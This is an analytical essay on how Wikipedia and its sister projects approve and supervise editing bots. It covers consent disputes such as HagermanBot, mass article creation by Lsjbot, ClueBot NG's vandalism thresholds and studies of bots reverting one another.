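One alternative to approving each task is to approve the bot's owner. An editor suggested this on the talk page of *Bots* on Wiktionary, Wikipedia's sister dictionary. The editor accepted that nobody can reasonably undo a bad type of edit by hand on thousands of pages, but thought that a trustworthy owner could promise not to have the bot do anything they would not do themselves in good conscience.

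That promise would stop a careless or malicious operator, but not a sincere one who is wrong about what other editors want. Someone enthusiastic enough to write a bot may not be the best judge of that. Requiring approval for each task makes the operator describe it to other people, who can object before there is anything to undo. This delays bots, so English Wikipedia lets its approvals group give trusted operators quick decisions. In practice, then, the process also relies a good deal on personal trust.

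A program that only reads pages needs no approval, because it makes no logged actions. Operators may also test a bot without approval, from any account, on pages set aside for testing, if the edits are few and slow. Automated editing of the operator's own user pages is exempt too.

The rules invite people who edit very quickly by hand to apply for approval if they are in doubt, but apparently they hardly ever do. In July 2023 the editor Paradise Chronicle searched the archive for requests filed because of the rules on bot-like editing or mass page creation, found none, and asked on Wikipedia's Bot Approvals Group talk page whether there had ever been any. Another editor, Headbomb, could not recall a successful one, although plenty of people had asked on a noticeboard how to go about it. The usual reply was to ask whether they had consensus. Headbomb also remembered administrators blocking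 people over such editing. Advance approval therefore seems to work mainly for people who already think they are running a bot.

### Adminbots and source code

An adminbot goes through the same kind of request, but its operator must be an administrator and must show before filing that editors want the bot. *Bots/Requests for approval/DYKToolsAdminBot* (2023) shows why the second condition matters.

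"Did you know" is a section of Wikipedia's Main Page that presents facts from new or recently improved articles. RoySmith, an administrator, proposed a bot that would stop most editors from renaming these articles shortly before and while they appear there. It would cover about ten articles a day. To prepare, RoySmith published the code, listed its known problems, and ran the bot on a separate test wiki where reviewers could try it.

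SD0001, a member of the approvals group, soon found that the plan could strip articles of their existing protection against renaming. The bot would replace that protection with a stronger kind, then later remove the stronger kind without restoring the original. RoySmith at first thought this too rare to worry about, then counted 176 featured articles from 2022 that had had such protection at some point. In the ones RoySmith checked, it had either expired beforehand or come afterwards, but the total was higher than expected.

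For a week, the discussion was almost entirely technical. Then Primefac, another editor, asked whether RoySmith had notified the administrators' noticeboard. RoySmith had not realised this was necessary, and posted a notice. Twelve minutes later HJ Mitchell, an administrator, objected that Wikipedia's policy is against protecting pages before anything has happened to them, and called the bot "a solution in search of a problem". The earlier agreement had come from the talk page of "Did you know" itself. SD0001 put the request on hold while RoySmith asked at the Village Pump. Most people there were opposed, and SD0001 denied the request on 1 April.

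The bot's code was public throughout, but this did not settle whether editors wanted the task done. Public code can still help a great deal in checking whether a bot works, as Anomie's review showed. Wikipedia's bot policy encourages operators to publish their code but does not require it.

There are reasons not to require operators to publish their source code. Vandals could study an anti-vandalism bot's rules to learn what it misses, and volunteers may be reluctant to show rough code they wrote for themselves. Publication also offers less assurance than it seems to, because nobody can easily tell whether an operator is running the published version. The term "source code" can be vague, too. ButlerBlogBot's request for approval gave its source as AutoWikiBrowser, the tool it used, and did not include the search patterns that determined its edits.

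Letting reviewers see the code on request, as adminbot operators already must, gets most of the benefit and avoids most of these problems. There seems to be little reason to limit this requirement to adminbots, since the date bot could have blanked thousands of articles without administrator powers.

### How often requests fail on Wikidata

Wikidata, the shared database, also approves bots task by task, and operators often have to make 50 to 250 test edits. The main difference is that whoever takes part in the discussion makes the decision, and an administrator or bureaucrat then closes it. For *Approving Automation* (2019), Farda-Sarbas, Zhu and colleagues collected the 683 bot requests that Wikidata's editors had closed between October 2012 and July 2018. Two were no longer available. Two of the researchers read the other 681 and classified them by task, data source and, where a request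 failed, the reason. They compared their work on small batches and revised their categories until they agreed on 39 of 40 requests.

Wikidata's editors approved 600 requests, or 88%. On average, five people took part in each. The other 81 failed for these reasons:

| Main reason | Requests |
|---|---|
| Operator inactive or did not answer questions | 35 |
| Operator withdrew | 14 |
| Another bot or tool already did the task | 9 |
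| No consensus | 6 |
| Editors did not trust the operator | 6 |
| Task not needed | 5 |
| No bot flag needed | 3 |
| Application left blank | 2 |
| Against bot policy | 1 |

Farda-Sarbas and colleagues conclude that inactive operators caused more requests to fail than refusal by the community did. Only 12 requests, less than 2% of the total, failed for lack of consensus or trust, while 49 ended because the operator left or gave up.

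But some operators gave up because of opposition. ImplicatorBot would have added facts implied by existing ones. For example, if a mother's entry listed her daughter, the bot would have added the mother to the daughter's entry. Editors wanted this done but worried about vandalism and about the extra work if Wikidata's structure changed. After 21 people joined the discussion, the operator withdrew, "sick and tired of the bickering". Phenobot, which was supposed to correct the names of species, introduced errors from a database that editors considered unreliable. They asked the operator to undo the edits, but the operator disappeared for two years, and somebody eventually closed the request. Neither case counts as a refusal, although objections seem to be why both requests failed.

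The approval rate does not show whether the reviewers were strict. A high rate could mean that reviewers approved everything, or that careful reviewers got operators to fix their bots before approving them. More worryingly, 24 of the approved requests did not make clear what the bot would do. About half of these were extremely brief or confusingly written. The researchers suggest that editors approved such requests because they trusted the operators. That may have worked well enough, but it undermines the idea of approving a task, because nobody can later show that a bot exceeded a description that was never clear.

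Editors could also reject applicants they did not trust. The three operators of ElphiBot supplied their code and described a clear task, but editors turned them down because they had reversed the bot's mistakes manually without fixing the bug.

Farda-Sarbas and colleagues did not compare the approved tasks with what the bots later did, so the study cannot show whether approval prevented bad edits. Its figures also may not apply to English Wikipedia, where a standing group makes the approval decisions.

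### Programmers judging programmers

Wikipedia's bot policy describes members of the approvals group as people with experience of writing and running bots, so in effect bot developers judge one another's bots. They may be keener on automation than most editors, and a member who is strict with a colleague's bot may later need that colleague's approval for their own.

Other editors have some say in who joins the group. Candidates announce themselves on its talk page and must advertise the discussion in two general forums for editors and two places that concern bots. After a week, an uninvolved bureaucrat decides the result. In 2008 the nominations briefly appeared on the page where editors choose administrators, which many more people follow. The Signpost's *BAG, CU nominations* (2008) reported that nearly 90% of those who commented in a straw poll opposed having them there.

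The best reply to the objection is that much of the work requires a programmer. A panel of ordinary editors would not have noticed that the date bot mishandled 30 February. Programmers can also be hard on each other, as Anomie was on Harej. The group is supposed to leave the question of whether a task is desirable to other editors, and it needs evidence of their consensus. Any of them can comment on a request or later ask for an approval to be reviewed.

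I find this mostly convincing for requests that other editors know about.

The DYKToolsAdminBot request was heading towards a decision on purely technical grounds until a notice brought in people from outside. The notice was required only because the bot needed administrator powers. For other bots, the policy encourages operators to tell the editors whose work the task affects, and reviewers often ask them to. But an operator who sees the task as routine may not think of anyone to tell.

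## Whose agreement a bot needs

A bot can work exactly as described and still be unwelcome, because it can have one of three kinds of agreement without the others. The Bot Approvals Group decides on technical approval by judging whether the program is sound. Editors in general decide by consensus whether they want the task done. The people whose comments or pages the bot changes may still refuse consent when both groups have agreed.

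### Approval without consensus

The date-unlinking bot had consensus long before it had a working program. Yobot, an approved bot, had the opposite problem. In 2011 it was replacing the codes for Greek letters with the letters themselves, as its operator intended. On Wikipedia's bot policy talk page (*Bot policy/Archive 25*, 2011–12), an editor called Jc3s5h objected that a capital alpha looks just like a Latin A, so the next person to edit the page could not tell which it was.

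The editor Jc3s5h waited a week for a ruling from the Bot Approvals Group (BAG) and took its silence as a refusal to decide. Another editor replied that "BAG doesn't decide what's consensus really". In that editor's view, operators show the group that policy supports a task, and later complaints belong on the bot owners' noticeboard.

That left it unclear what the group should do with a sound program that nobody had clearly asked for. In February 2012 the editor Hellknowz rewrote part of Wikipedia's bot policy to state explicitly that the group may decline a request that fails to demonstrate consensus. The policy now also lists changes like Yobot's among those an unsupervised bot should not normally make.

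The policy warns that consensus among a few people on a quiet talk page has often caused controversy once the wider community heard of it. This is roughly what happened to DYKToolsAdminBot, whose support came from the talk page of the section it was meant to serve.

### HagermanBot

The best-documented dispute about consent was over a small task, signing comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. In 2006 these pages worked like any other wiki page, so a comment carried no name unless its writer added one, usually by typing four tildes, which inserted the name and time. A guideline asked people to do this, but many forgot, and other editors sometimes added a notice saying who had written the comment. According to Geiger, an editor called ZeroOne added these notices by hand to eight comments in twenty minutes one October morning, and later suggested that a bot take over. The suggestion received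 about a dozen comments, but no decision was reached.

Another editor, Hagerman, then wrote such a bot, possibly without knowing of the suggestion, and applied for approval on 1 December. Tawker, a member of the approvals group, asked for a proof of concept and had one technical question. Nobody else had commented when Tawker approved the bot about 24 hours later. HagermanBot started work on 3 December, signed 790 comments on its first day and made slightly more than 5,000 edits over the next five days.

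Hagerman quickly fixed some early bugs, but many complaints were about the bot working as intended. It signed comments before people could go back and do it themselves, and one editor found the resulting notice "embarrassing". Some people did not want a bot editing messages on their own talk pages, and others did not want it editing anything they had written.

Sensemaker, an editor in the last group, ended comments with a typed "-Sensemaker". The bot did not recognise this as a signature, so it kept adding a notice that the comment was unsigned. After about a dozen notices, Sensemaker asked how to stop them. Hagerman agreed within ten minutes to exempt Sensemaker's comments and changed the code soon afterwards. Hagerman reversed the change after another editor, Fyslee, pointed out that a typed name does not show when a comment was written. Sensemaker complained about the reversal in an unsigned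 comment, which the bot then signed.

Sensemaker asked the approvals group to require an opt-out. Hagerman's supporters said that the community had already agreed on signatures, so anyone who disliked the bot should first get the guideline changed. The critics replied that agreeing to a guideline was different from agreeing to have a program enforce it on every comment, and that Hagerman needed consensus for automated enforcement.

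There were already two ways to make the bot skip an edit, but Hagerman had meant them for banners and other text that did not need a signature, and begged people not to use them to avoid signing. On 6 December the editor Rich Farmbrough recommended adding a list of people for the bot to leave alone. Farmbrough thought that Hagerman was right about the guideline and that anyone was free to add a missing name or time to someone else's comment, but still favored the list on the principle that "bots are better behaved than people". Hagerman agreed to the list the next day.

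### The exclusion tag

About a week later, an editor called PockingtonDan launched PocKleanBot, which left messages for people when an article they had edited needed cleaning up. PockingtonDan had not asked for approval, and the bot was soon banned. Many editors wanted it to message only people who had signed up, but PockingtonDan said the bot would be useless unless it could send unsolicited messages.

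Farmbrough again suggested an opt-out, this time one that could work for every bot. Anyone could put a short tag, "nobots", on a page. Readers don't see it, but a bot can find it in the page's code and skip the page. A variant allows only the bots listed in it. The tag works only if operators write their bots to look for it. PocKleanBot's operator eventually withdrew the bot, but the tag caught on.

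HagermanBot began to respect the tag on 18 December, and Hagerman coined the term "exclusion compliant" for bots that respected it. Two days later, Ram-Man, the operator of Rambot and by then a member of the approvals group, approved a message-delivering bot called AzaBot and asked its operator, AzaToth, to make it compliant. AzaToth wrote and published 75 lines of code to do this. Other programmers cut the code to four lines and translated it into five languages, and the common toolkits for writing bots eventually included the check by default.

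Compliance was never compulsory for all bots, but many operators had to explain to the approvals group why theirs should be exempt. The group was stricter with newsletter bots, which multiplied in 2007. It expected them to offer an opt-out and explain it in every newsletter, and refused some requests that did not. Geiger reports that the approval rules were then changed to include this requirement. The May 2024 policy only encourages the practice.

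### Should a common rule allow exceptions?

Hagerman's supporters had a good argument against any opt-out. Signatures mainly help other people, who need to know who said what and when, so someone who refuses to sign makes a discussion harder to follow. People had also long been adding missing signatures by hand, and few had objected.

The critics' best reply was that perfect enforcement changes a rule. When volunteers signed only some comments, sometimes days or weeks late, people who disliked the guideline could mostly ignore it. Geiger borrows the sociologist Bruno Latour's comparison to a speed bump, which slows an ambulance as well as a reckless driver. The editors who adopted the guideline probably did not imagine it being applied to every comment within moments.

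The opt-out was a reasonable compromise because it exempted people from the bot but not from the guideline, and they could still sign their comments by hand. Readers also keep almost the full benefit of the bot if only a few editors, say 2%, opt out. An opt-out would make no sense for a bot that reverts vandalism, because vandals would be the first to use it.

But the opt-out list did not answer every objection. On 11 December, when the list already existed, an editor called Rory096 wrote that the bot should sign only for people who had asked it to. Rory096 was objecting partly on behalf of editors who had never heard of the bot, and letting Rory096 opt out did not help them. Still, an opt-in list would have defeated the bot's purpose, because people who forget to sign are unlikely to remember to register for a signing service.

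Hagerman came to rely on the opt-out list when people complained. In January 2007 someone asked, "Who gave you the right to do this?" Hagerman pointed to the bot's approval and invited the person to opt out. Geiger observes that the list satisfied people who were merely annoyed and weakened claims that the bot violated editors' rights, since anyone could opt out.

Opting out makes most sense for someone's own messages and user pages. On an article, an opt-out tag would let one editor keep compliant bots away from a page that belongs to everyone.

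### Bots that write articles

When a bot creates an article, no page exists yet, so there is nobody to ask for consent. The bot most affects the article's readers and the people who will have to maintain it. Wikipedia's language editions have reached opposite conclusions about whether that maintenance is worth taking on.

The most productive bot of this kind was Lsjbot, which the Swedish linguist Sverker Johansson ran on the Swedish, Cebuano and Waray editions. Lsjbot took facts, mostly about species and places, from online databases and fitted them into a few hundred prewritten sentences, such as "The X is a Y that belongs to the Z family" (Phiddian, 2025, *Wikipedia's largest non-English version was created by a bot*). Cebuano, a language of the southern Philippines, is the native language of Johansson's wife, who helped write its sentences.

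By July 2014 Lsjbot had created 2.7 million articles, at a rate of up to 10,000 a day. *Bot-created Wikipedia articles covered in the Wall Street Journal* (The ed17, 2014) reported that the Cebuano Wikipedia had just become the twelfth edition to pass a million articles, and that five of the twelve had relied heavily on automated creation. By January 2019 Lsjbot had created 9.5 million articles, about two-thirds of them in Cebuano.

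Alshahrani, Alshahrani and Matthews (2023), in *DEPTH+*, used Wikimedia's statistics to count articles created by any account that had the bot flag or "bot" in its name. These accounts had created 99.6% of the articles in Cebuano, 90% in Waray, 68% in Swedish and over 58% in Vietnamese. Other accounts had created only about 24,000 of the 6.1 million Cebuano articles.

English Wikipedia's rule on mass creation would have required Lsjbot to get approval first, since the bot created 10,000 articles a day and the suggested threshold is 50. No such rule covers all Wikipedia editions. A common policy against the overuse of bots, proposed in January 2008, still lacked consensus in 2014, so each edition decides for itself.

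| Edition | Articles bots created | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Lombard | Over 100,000 in 2007 | Editors suspended automated creation and deleted most of the articles |
| Volapük | Over 100,000 in 2007 | Two proposals to close or empty the edition failed, but most of the articles were gone by the end of 2022 |
| Swedish | Well over 1 million | Editors first agreed to Lsjbot, then withdrew their support; the edition shrank from about 3.8 million articles in 2016 to 2.6 million |
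| Waray | About 1.1 million | Editors could not agree on automated creation, and Lsjbot stopped |
| Cebuano | About 6.1 million | A 2018 proposal to delete the whole edition failed |

### The Volapük dispute

Volapük, a language that a German priest invented in the 19th century, has perhaps 200 speakers. In 2007 Sérgio Meira, an editor of the Volapük Wikipedia, began using a program to paste facts about towns in France, Italy and the United States into translated templates. The edition grew from some 5,000 articles in June to over 110,000 by November, overtaking the Arabic, Turkish and Korean editions. Meira hoped that doing something "a little crazy" would interest new people in the language. The idea came from English Wikipedia's articles on US cities, most of which Rambot had started.

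Chuck Smith, the founder of the Esperanto edition, asked why Meira was putting quantity so far ahead of quality. On 21 September someone proposed closing the Volapük edition. The discussion on Meta-Wiki lasted more than six weeks and ended with a decision to keep the edition. A second proposal, made on Christmas Day, would have deleted every bot-made article and moved the rest to a site for trial editions. It failed in January.

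Outsiders had some reason to care, because people compared editions by their number of articles, and a hobby project now ranked above encyclopedias with millions of potential readers. But deleting another edition's articles is a drastic way to correct a ranking. Meira found a better way the day after the first proposal failed, by starting a list that ranked editions by the length of their articles on a fixed set of important subjects.

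Local consensus was also a weak check on Meira. It normally protects a wiki because an operator has to persuade other people, but in an edition with a few regular editors, the operator may be a large part of the community.

### Coverage and upkeep

Supporters of article-writing bots argue that small languages would otherwise have very little coverage. Johansson also argued that volunteers write mostly about their own interests, and there is some evidence for this. Phiddian reports that Heather Ford, a researcher in Sydney, and her colleagues compared how the English and Cebuano editions covered Australia. The English edition covered cities more and natural features less than the database entries did. Databases also have gaps, but these differ from the gaps volunteers leave.

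Having many articles did not bring the Cebuano edition many readers. It gets tens of thousands of page views a month from the Philippines, while English Wikipedia gets more than 100 million. Even if Cebuano got 90,000 views, each to a different article, more than 98% of its articles would get none from the Philippines that month. The Tagalog edition gets about 2 million, although its editors have halved it from some 80,000 articles by removing short ones. Tagalog is more widely spoken, so the comparison doesn't show that bots put readers off. Josh Lim, who edits other Philippine-language editions, blames the low readership on a colonial history that devalued local languages.

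Johansson had hoped the articles would attract a "critical mass" of readers and editors. They did not, which was one reason for retiring Lsjbot, along with the debate over its use. The bot has been largely inactive since 2021. Figures from Alshahrani and colleagues imply that, from the Cebuano edition's start to 2023, accounts not identified as bots made at most one edit for every three articles.

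As Meira knew, people did come to expand Rambot's town articles. But English Wikipedia had a large and growing supply of editors, many of whom lived in or near the towns. The Cebuano case suggests that a bot does little to bring in volunteers, though it can give them something to work on.

Critics mainly complain that nobody looks after the pages. Wikipedia's essay on bot-created articles lists other objections, including that the articles are bland and may cover subjects of dubious notability. In a comment on The ed17's report, the editor Kaldari said that species bots often copy from non-specialist databases, which include species that biologists no longer recognise. The articles then go out of date and spread to other editions. Cebuano's articles also had grammatical errors and some factual ones. A small group of Philippine volunteers worked with Johansson on improvements, but one of them,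 Irvin Sto. Tomas, told Phiddian that the work was more than volunteers alone could manage. Checking each of Cebuano's bot-made articles once, at one minute per article, would take one person about 50 years of full-time work.

It is harder to measure upkeep directly. Wikimedia publishes a figure called depth, meant to show how much people collaborate on an edition:

depth = (edits ÷ articles) × (other pages ÷ articles) × (1 − articles ÷ all pages)

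Depth is poor evidence for either side, because it also counts bots' edits, user pages and redirects. The 2014 figures seem to support the critics, with German at 90, Vietnamese at 18 and Swedish at 11. By 2023, however, the Vietnamese figure was 719, largely because the edition had 14 other pages for every article. Volapük's depth rose from 15 to 277 in six months after its bot-made articles were deleted, because the formula divides by the number of articles twice.

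In *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024) tested for near-duplicates instead. They measured the overlap between two articles as the text they share divided by all the text in either, and discarded the repeated article when the overlap exceeded 0.85. This removed 80% of Cebuano's articles, 58% of Vietnamese, 47% of Swedish and 35% of Dutch.

This confirms that the articles are formulaic, but they may still be useful. Two articles on rivers may differ only in name, length and location, but those are the facts a reader would look for. Tatariya and colleagues were interested in text for training language models, and such repetition adds little to that training. They also put 113 editions in languages with few digital resources into their top quality tier, so a small edition does not have to fill up with repeated text. However, the tiers reflect only how much text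 the filters removed, so an edition with 300 short but distinct articles could rank high and still give readers almost no information.

Choess, another editor who commented on The ed17's report, suggested that a bot create a short article only when someone has a fact or picture to add. That would keep much of the benefit, and every article would start with at least one interested person. A third editor, Andrew Gray, said it was nearly possible to go further and generate basic descriptions from Wikidata whenever a reader asked for one. Corrections to the shared data would then reach every language, and no edition would have millions of separate pages to maintain.

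This would still leave the problem of editions with hardly any editors. Philippine volunteers strongly opposed the proposal to delete the Cebuano edition, but Greenlandic, an official language with roughly 60,000 speakers, had no comparable group. A Language Committee member commented in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* that only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades, and that machine translation had often filled the articles with nonsense that could misrepresent the language. The committee accepted the proposal to close the edition.

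## Supervision while a bot runs

A bot does most of its work after approval, when nobody has to check its individual edits any more. English Wikipedia tries to keep those edits easy to find and limits what a bot may do without supervision.

### What other editors can see

A bot needs an account separate from its operator's. Under Wikipedia's bot policy, the account's name should make clear that a program is editing, usually by ending in "Bot". The account's user page must identify the operator and describe the bot's tasks, including how often and how fast it runs. Because the account is separate, anyone who finds a bad edit can look through the bot's other edits in the account's list of contributions without first having to separate them from the operator's own.

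A bot may edit only while logged in. A bot can lose its login and keep editing, but those edits don't appear under its approved account. To prevent this, the policy requires new bots to use a check called assertion, which makes MediaWiki refuse edits from a bot that is logged out. Older bots that have edited while logged out must use it too.

Edit summaries help people follow a bot's work without comparing versions of each page. But the operator writes a bot's summaries in advance, so they describe what the program is supposed to do. If the program has a fault, the summary may well misdescribe the edit.

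The Bot Activity Monitor checks whether bots have edited recently, so it would not catch a bot that is still editing but making mistakes. According to Wikipedia's bot dictionary, it is mostly useful for telling operators that a bot has crashed.

The bot flag makes supervision harder because it hides the edits of the accounts that tend to edit fastest, and people can also filter those edits out of their watchlists. *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) explains that some approvals groups therefore approve a bot but withhold the flag so that its edits stay visible. English Wikipedia expects bots without the flag to edit more slowly, since their edits take up space on people's watchlists.

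Anyone who suspects a problem can still look through the bot's list of contributions, but people are less likely to come across a mistake by chance.

### Speed and the work of checking

Bots may usually make up to twenty edits a minute, but under the policy they should edit more slowly when a task is not urgent. Renaming a category, for example, is less urgent than removing vandalism, which readers see until someone removes it. Bots on trial, and approved bots doing all but the most urgent work, should run at a rate that "permits review of their edits when necessary".

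Supervision can't mean reviewing every edit when a bot runs at the ceiling of 20 edits a minute, or 28,800 a day. At 15 seconds each, checking them would take 120 hours, or an eight-hour day for 15 people. One person working without breaks could check four edits a minute.

Checking a sample is more realistic, and it works well if a bot is badly broken. If one edit in ten is bad, someone who checks 30 edits, which takes less than eight minutes, has a 96% chance of seeing at least one bad one. Rarer mistakes are much harder to find. A volunteer could check 240 of the day's edits in an hour. Even if they found no mistakes, the same calculation as for a trial shows that the error rate could still be about 1.2%, or some 360 bad edits a day.

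The cap on edit speed is probably more useful for limiting the damage. At twenty edits a minute, a faulty bot makes 1,200 edits in each hour it runs unnoticed, and these take five hours to check. At 200 edits a minute, an hour's edits would take 50 hours to check. Few bots run at the maximum speed all day, and many finish their tasks in much less than a day.

Bots that use the maxlag setting also slow down when the servers are busy. This protects the servers but does little to help reviewers. It lets bots speed up in quiet periods, when fewer people are probably around to notice a problem.

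The same is true of the limits that the Wikimedia Foundation announced for March and April 2026 on requests to its API, the interface through which programs read and edit its sites. A message on Wikitech-l (2026), a mailing list for Wikimedia's developers, gave rough limits of hundreds of requests an hour for anonymous programs and several thousand for those that log in. Accounts with the bot flag and programs that run on Toolforge, the Foundation's hosting service for volunteers' tools, are exempt for now. Even without an exemption, a logged-in bot that makes two requests per edit would need 2,400 requests an hour to make twenty edits a minute.

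Some volunteers thought the new limits would affect the wrong people. Sohom Datta wrote on the list that getting a bot flag on English Wikipedia could take a month or more, and that there was no evidence that volunteers' own bots were overloading the servers. The reply was that the Toolforge exemption and the higher limits for logged-in programs should be enough for most of these bots.

### Changes that depend on context

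The ban on unsupervised spelling corrections also covers other changes that depend on context, such as converting text from one regional variety of English to another or labelling an article's wording as evasive. A bot that changed "color" to "colour" throughout an article would also change it in quotations and in the titles of American books.

The ban prevents mistakes that an operator can't foresee and also makes bots easier to supervise. A reviewer can see at a glance that a bot has removed a category that no longer exists. But to check a change of wording, the reviewer has to read the sentence and perhaps look up its source, which can take far longer than 15 seconds.

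Wikipedia's bot dictionary says that most requests for unsupervised bots fail if the edits depend on context, with the important exception of bots that remove vandalism. Recognising vandalism depends heavily on context. The word "idiot" is probably abuse in a politician's biography, but it belongs in an article about Dostoevsky's novel *The Idiot*. Editors still let bots remove vandalism unsupervised, and accept that the bots will also remove some good edits.

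### How ClueBot NG works

ClueBot NG is the main example. Earlier anti-vandalism bots used lists of forbidden words and simple rules that people had written by hand. According to Wikipedia's *User:ClueBot NG*, the bot's own user page, those methods caught only 5 to 10% of vandalism and made quite a few mistakes. ClueBot NG uses machine learning, and its training data are edits that people have already classified as vandalism or constructive. It processes a new edit as follows:

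1. For each word the edit adds, the program estimates the probability of vandalism from how often vandals and other editors added that word in the training data. It combines these estimates, so ordinary words can lower the result as well as suspicious words raise it. A separate calculation does the same for two-word phrases.
2. A neural network takes these results and other statistics about the edit, all scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It produces a single score, also between 0 and 1, with higher scores for likelier vandalism.
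3. The program compares the score with a fixed threshold. If the score is lower, it leaves the edit alone.
4. If the score is higher, a few simple filters can still save the edit. The bot does not revert people on an approved list, or people with many edits and few warnings. It also does not normally revert the same person on the same page more than once a day.

If the edit gets through all these steps, the bot restores the previous version and leaves a message on the editor's talk page. The whole process sometimes takes ten seconds or more.

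A person sets the threshold indirectly by choosing an acceptable false positive rate, the share of good edits that the bot may wrongly classify as vandalism. The software then finds the threshold that catches the most vandalism without exceeding that rate. It does this using edits that were not in the training data, each reviewed by at least two people. At the 0.1% rate listed in 2024, the bot catches about 40% of vandalism, compared with about 55% at an earlier setting of 0.25%.

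Overall accuracy would have been a poor basis for choosing the threshold, because most edits are not vandalism. The most accurate threshold classifies over 90% of edits correctly, but if 5% of edits were vandalism, a bot that never reverted anything would be right 95% of the time.

While ClueBot NG was still on trial, an editor called Access Denied pointed to two edits, apparently made in good faith, that the bot had reverted (*Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2*, 2010). Christopher Breneman, who wrote the detection software, replied that the false positive rate of 0.25% had generally been thought "an acceptable price" for removing over half of all vandalism. He added that most of the mistakes involved poor edits that had something in common with vandalism, and that the few that looked nothing like it should virtually disappear as the training data grew.

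By contrast, editors expect the operators of most other bots to fix the bots' mistakes. Because the filters protect people with many edits and few warnings, this bot's mistakes mainly affect newcomers, who are the least likely to have taken part in the discussion.

According to the bot's user page, an editor whose good edit it has reverted should make the edit again, remove the warning from their talk page and, if they wish, file a report. Because of the limit of one revert a day, the bot will normally leave the repeated edit alone. It will also leave a persistent vandal's repeated edits alone, so a person has to intervene in those cases. The maintainers look into the reports and keep a public list of them. Volunteers can also classify more edits for the training data through a separate website.

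That arrangement is reasonable for someone who understands it. But Geiger and Halfaker cite earlier research that found some newcomers do not know whether they are dealing with a person or a bot. A newcomer who thinks the message is an experienced editor's verdict may leave.

### How many of its reverts are wrong

A bot's false positive rate is the share of good edits that it wrongly reverts. The share of its reverts that are wrong is higher, because there are many more good edits than reverts. Suppose that people make 100,000 edits, of which 5% are vandalism, and that a bot with a false positive rate of 0.1% catches half of the vandalism. It correctly reverts 2,500 edits and wrongly reverts 95 of the 95,000 good ones, so 3.7% of its 2,595 reverts are wrong.

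In general, if *v* is the share of edits that are vandalism, *c* the share of vandalism the bot catches and *f* its false positive rate, then

share of reverts that are wrong = *f*(1 − *v*) ÷ [*f*(1 − *v*) + *cv*]

The table applies this to 100,000 edits. The first row is the example above, and the next two use the catch rates from the bot's user page.

| Vandalism among all edits | False positive rate | Vandalism caught | Vandal edits reverted | Good edits reverted | Share of reverts that are wrong |
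|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% | 50% | 2,500 | 95 | 3.7% |
| 5% | 0.1% | 40% | 2,000 | 95 | 4.5% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 55% | 2,750 | 238 | 8.0% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 40% | 400 | 99 | 19.8% |

Going from the stricter setting to the looser one removes another 750 vandal edits, but also about 143 more good ones. Roughly one in six of the extra reverts is wrong, which helps explain why the stricter setting is attractive even though it misses more vandalism. The last row shows that an unchanged bot's reverts can become less reliable because there is less vandalism to find.

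The actual error rate should be somewhat lower than the published figures, which do not take the final filters into account. This is hard to check against what happens on the site. In August 2023 Samwalton9-WMF (2023), in *What is the monthly edit rate of ClueBot NG?*, asked why the bot was editing less than it used to. The analysis that followed found that other accounts had undone about 16% of its reverts in the early days and about 8% in June 2023. Not all of these reverts were mistakes, since vandals also restore their own edits. The figure also misses any mistake where the newcomer gives up and nobody else notices.

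Wikimedia Foundation staff have studied similar bots on other editions. An investigation on Wikimedia Phabricator, where Wikimedia's developers track their work, first found that people undid about 10% of these bots' reverts on average, though again some of those people may have been the vandals themselves. In early 2026, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Quantitative analysis comparing anti-vandalism bots and Automoderator* counted a revert as a mistake only if someone other than the original editor had undone it. This gave error rates of 6.2% on the Simple English edition and 1.7% on the Romanian. This measure is better, but the Simple English figure covers a single week. Other numbers in the discussion imply that the bot made only about 32 reverts that week, so 6.2% probably means two mistakes.

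The same analysis shows the danger of reusing a threshold from another language edition. Automoderator is the Foundation's tool for automatically reverting bad edits. Foundation staff had used the Indonesian edition to estimate the score at which about 1% of its reverts would be mistakes. At that score, Automoderator would have reverted about 13% of the 4,508 Simple English edits in the sample, compared with 0.7% for the existing bot. People and bots together had actually reverted 509, or 11%. Samwalton9-WMF thought it unlikely that editors were missing many bad edits, and concluded that the threshold was probably wrong for Simple English.

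ClueBot NG's published error rates may also be out of date. The bot made between 1,500 and 2,500 reverts a day until early 2013, but only 150 to 200 a day from September 2022 to June 2023. DamianZaremba, one of its operators, said that as far as they knew nobody had retrained the model since the bot's approval, and that the thresholds had not changed either. If so, the live bot never got the improvement Breneman expected from more training data, and the published error rates probably describe edits from around 2010. Editors may have become better or worse at disguising vandalism since then.

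Nobody in the discussion could fully explain the drop. There might have been less vandalism, other filters might have been stopping more of it first, or the bot might have been short of computing power. Complaints were weak evidence. In July 2020 the system recorded 13,917 reports of false positives, nearly one for every revert the bot made that month, so most of them were almost certainly not genuine.

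### Do bots fight each other?

Bots also undo each other's edits. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) examined this in 13 language editions, from Wikipedia's start in 2001 to 2010 or 2011, and presented it as a sign that nobody was supervising the bots properly. PLOS ONE published the study in February 2017, and it got a lot of press coverage.

The researchers identified 1,549 bots by their account names or official status and checked user pages to confirm them. To find reverts, they computed a hash, a short code, from the full text of each version of an article. If a later version had the same hash as an earlier one, someone had restored the old text, and the researchers counted this as a revert of whoever had made the first edit after the earlier version.

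Over the decade, the average bot on English Wikipedia reverted other bots 105 times, while the average human editor reverted other people about three times. The average for bots was 185 on Portuguese Wikipedia and only 24 on German Wikipedia. Because bots make vastly more edits than people, reverts of other bots came to only about 0.2% of English bots' edits, whereas reverts of other people came to 7.9% of people's edits. Tsvetkova and colleagues pointed out that the higher averages did not mean that bots fought more than humans.

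The researchers were more struck by the pattern over time. Among pairs of English bots with any reverts between them, 46% had reverted in both directions, compared with 9% of human pairs. The typical gap between reverts was a month, and some exchanges went on for years. The researchers attributed the slow pace partly to bots working through articles systematically and partly to the bot policy, which they described as usually requiring ten seconds between edits. They concluded that the bots behaved "as unpredictably and as inefficiently as the humans", and that the bots' owners had not learned to spot conflicts sooner. The Oxford Internet Institute's press release, *computer bots are more like humans than you might think*, repeated the point that people fail to notice problems early enough.

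Most of the reverts came from bots that maintained interlanguage links, and the researchers suggested that differing naming rules between editions caused them. They believed the conflict had probably ended because Wikidata had taken over those links in 2013.

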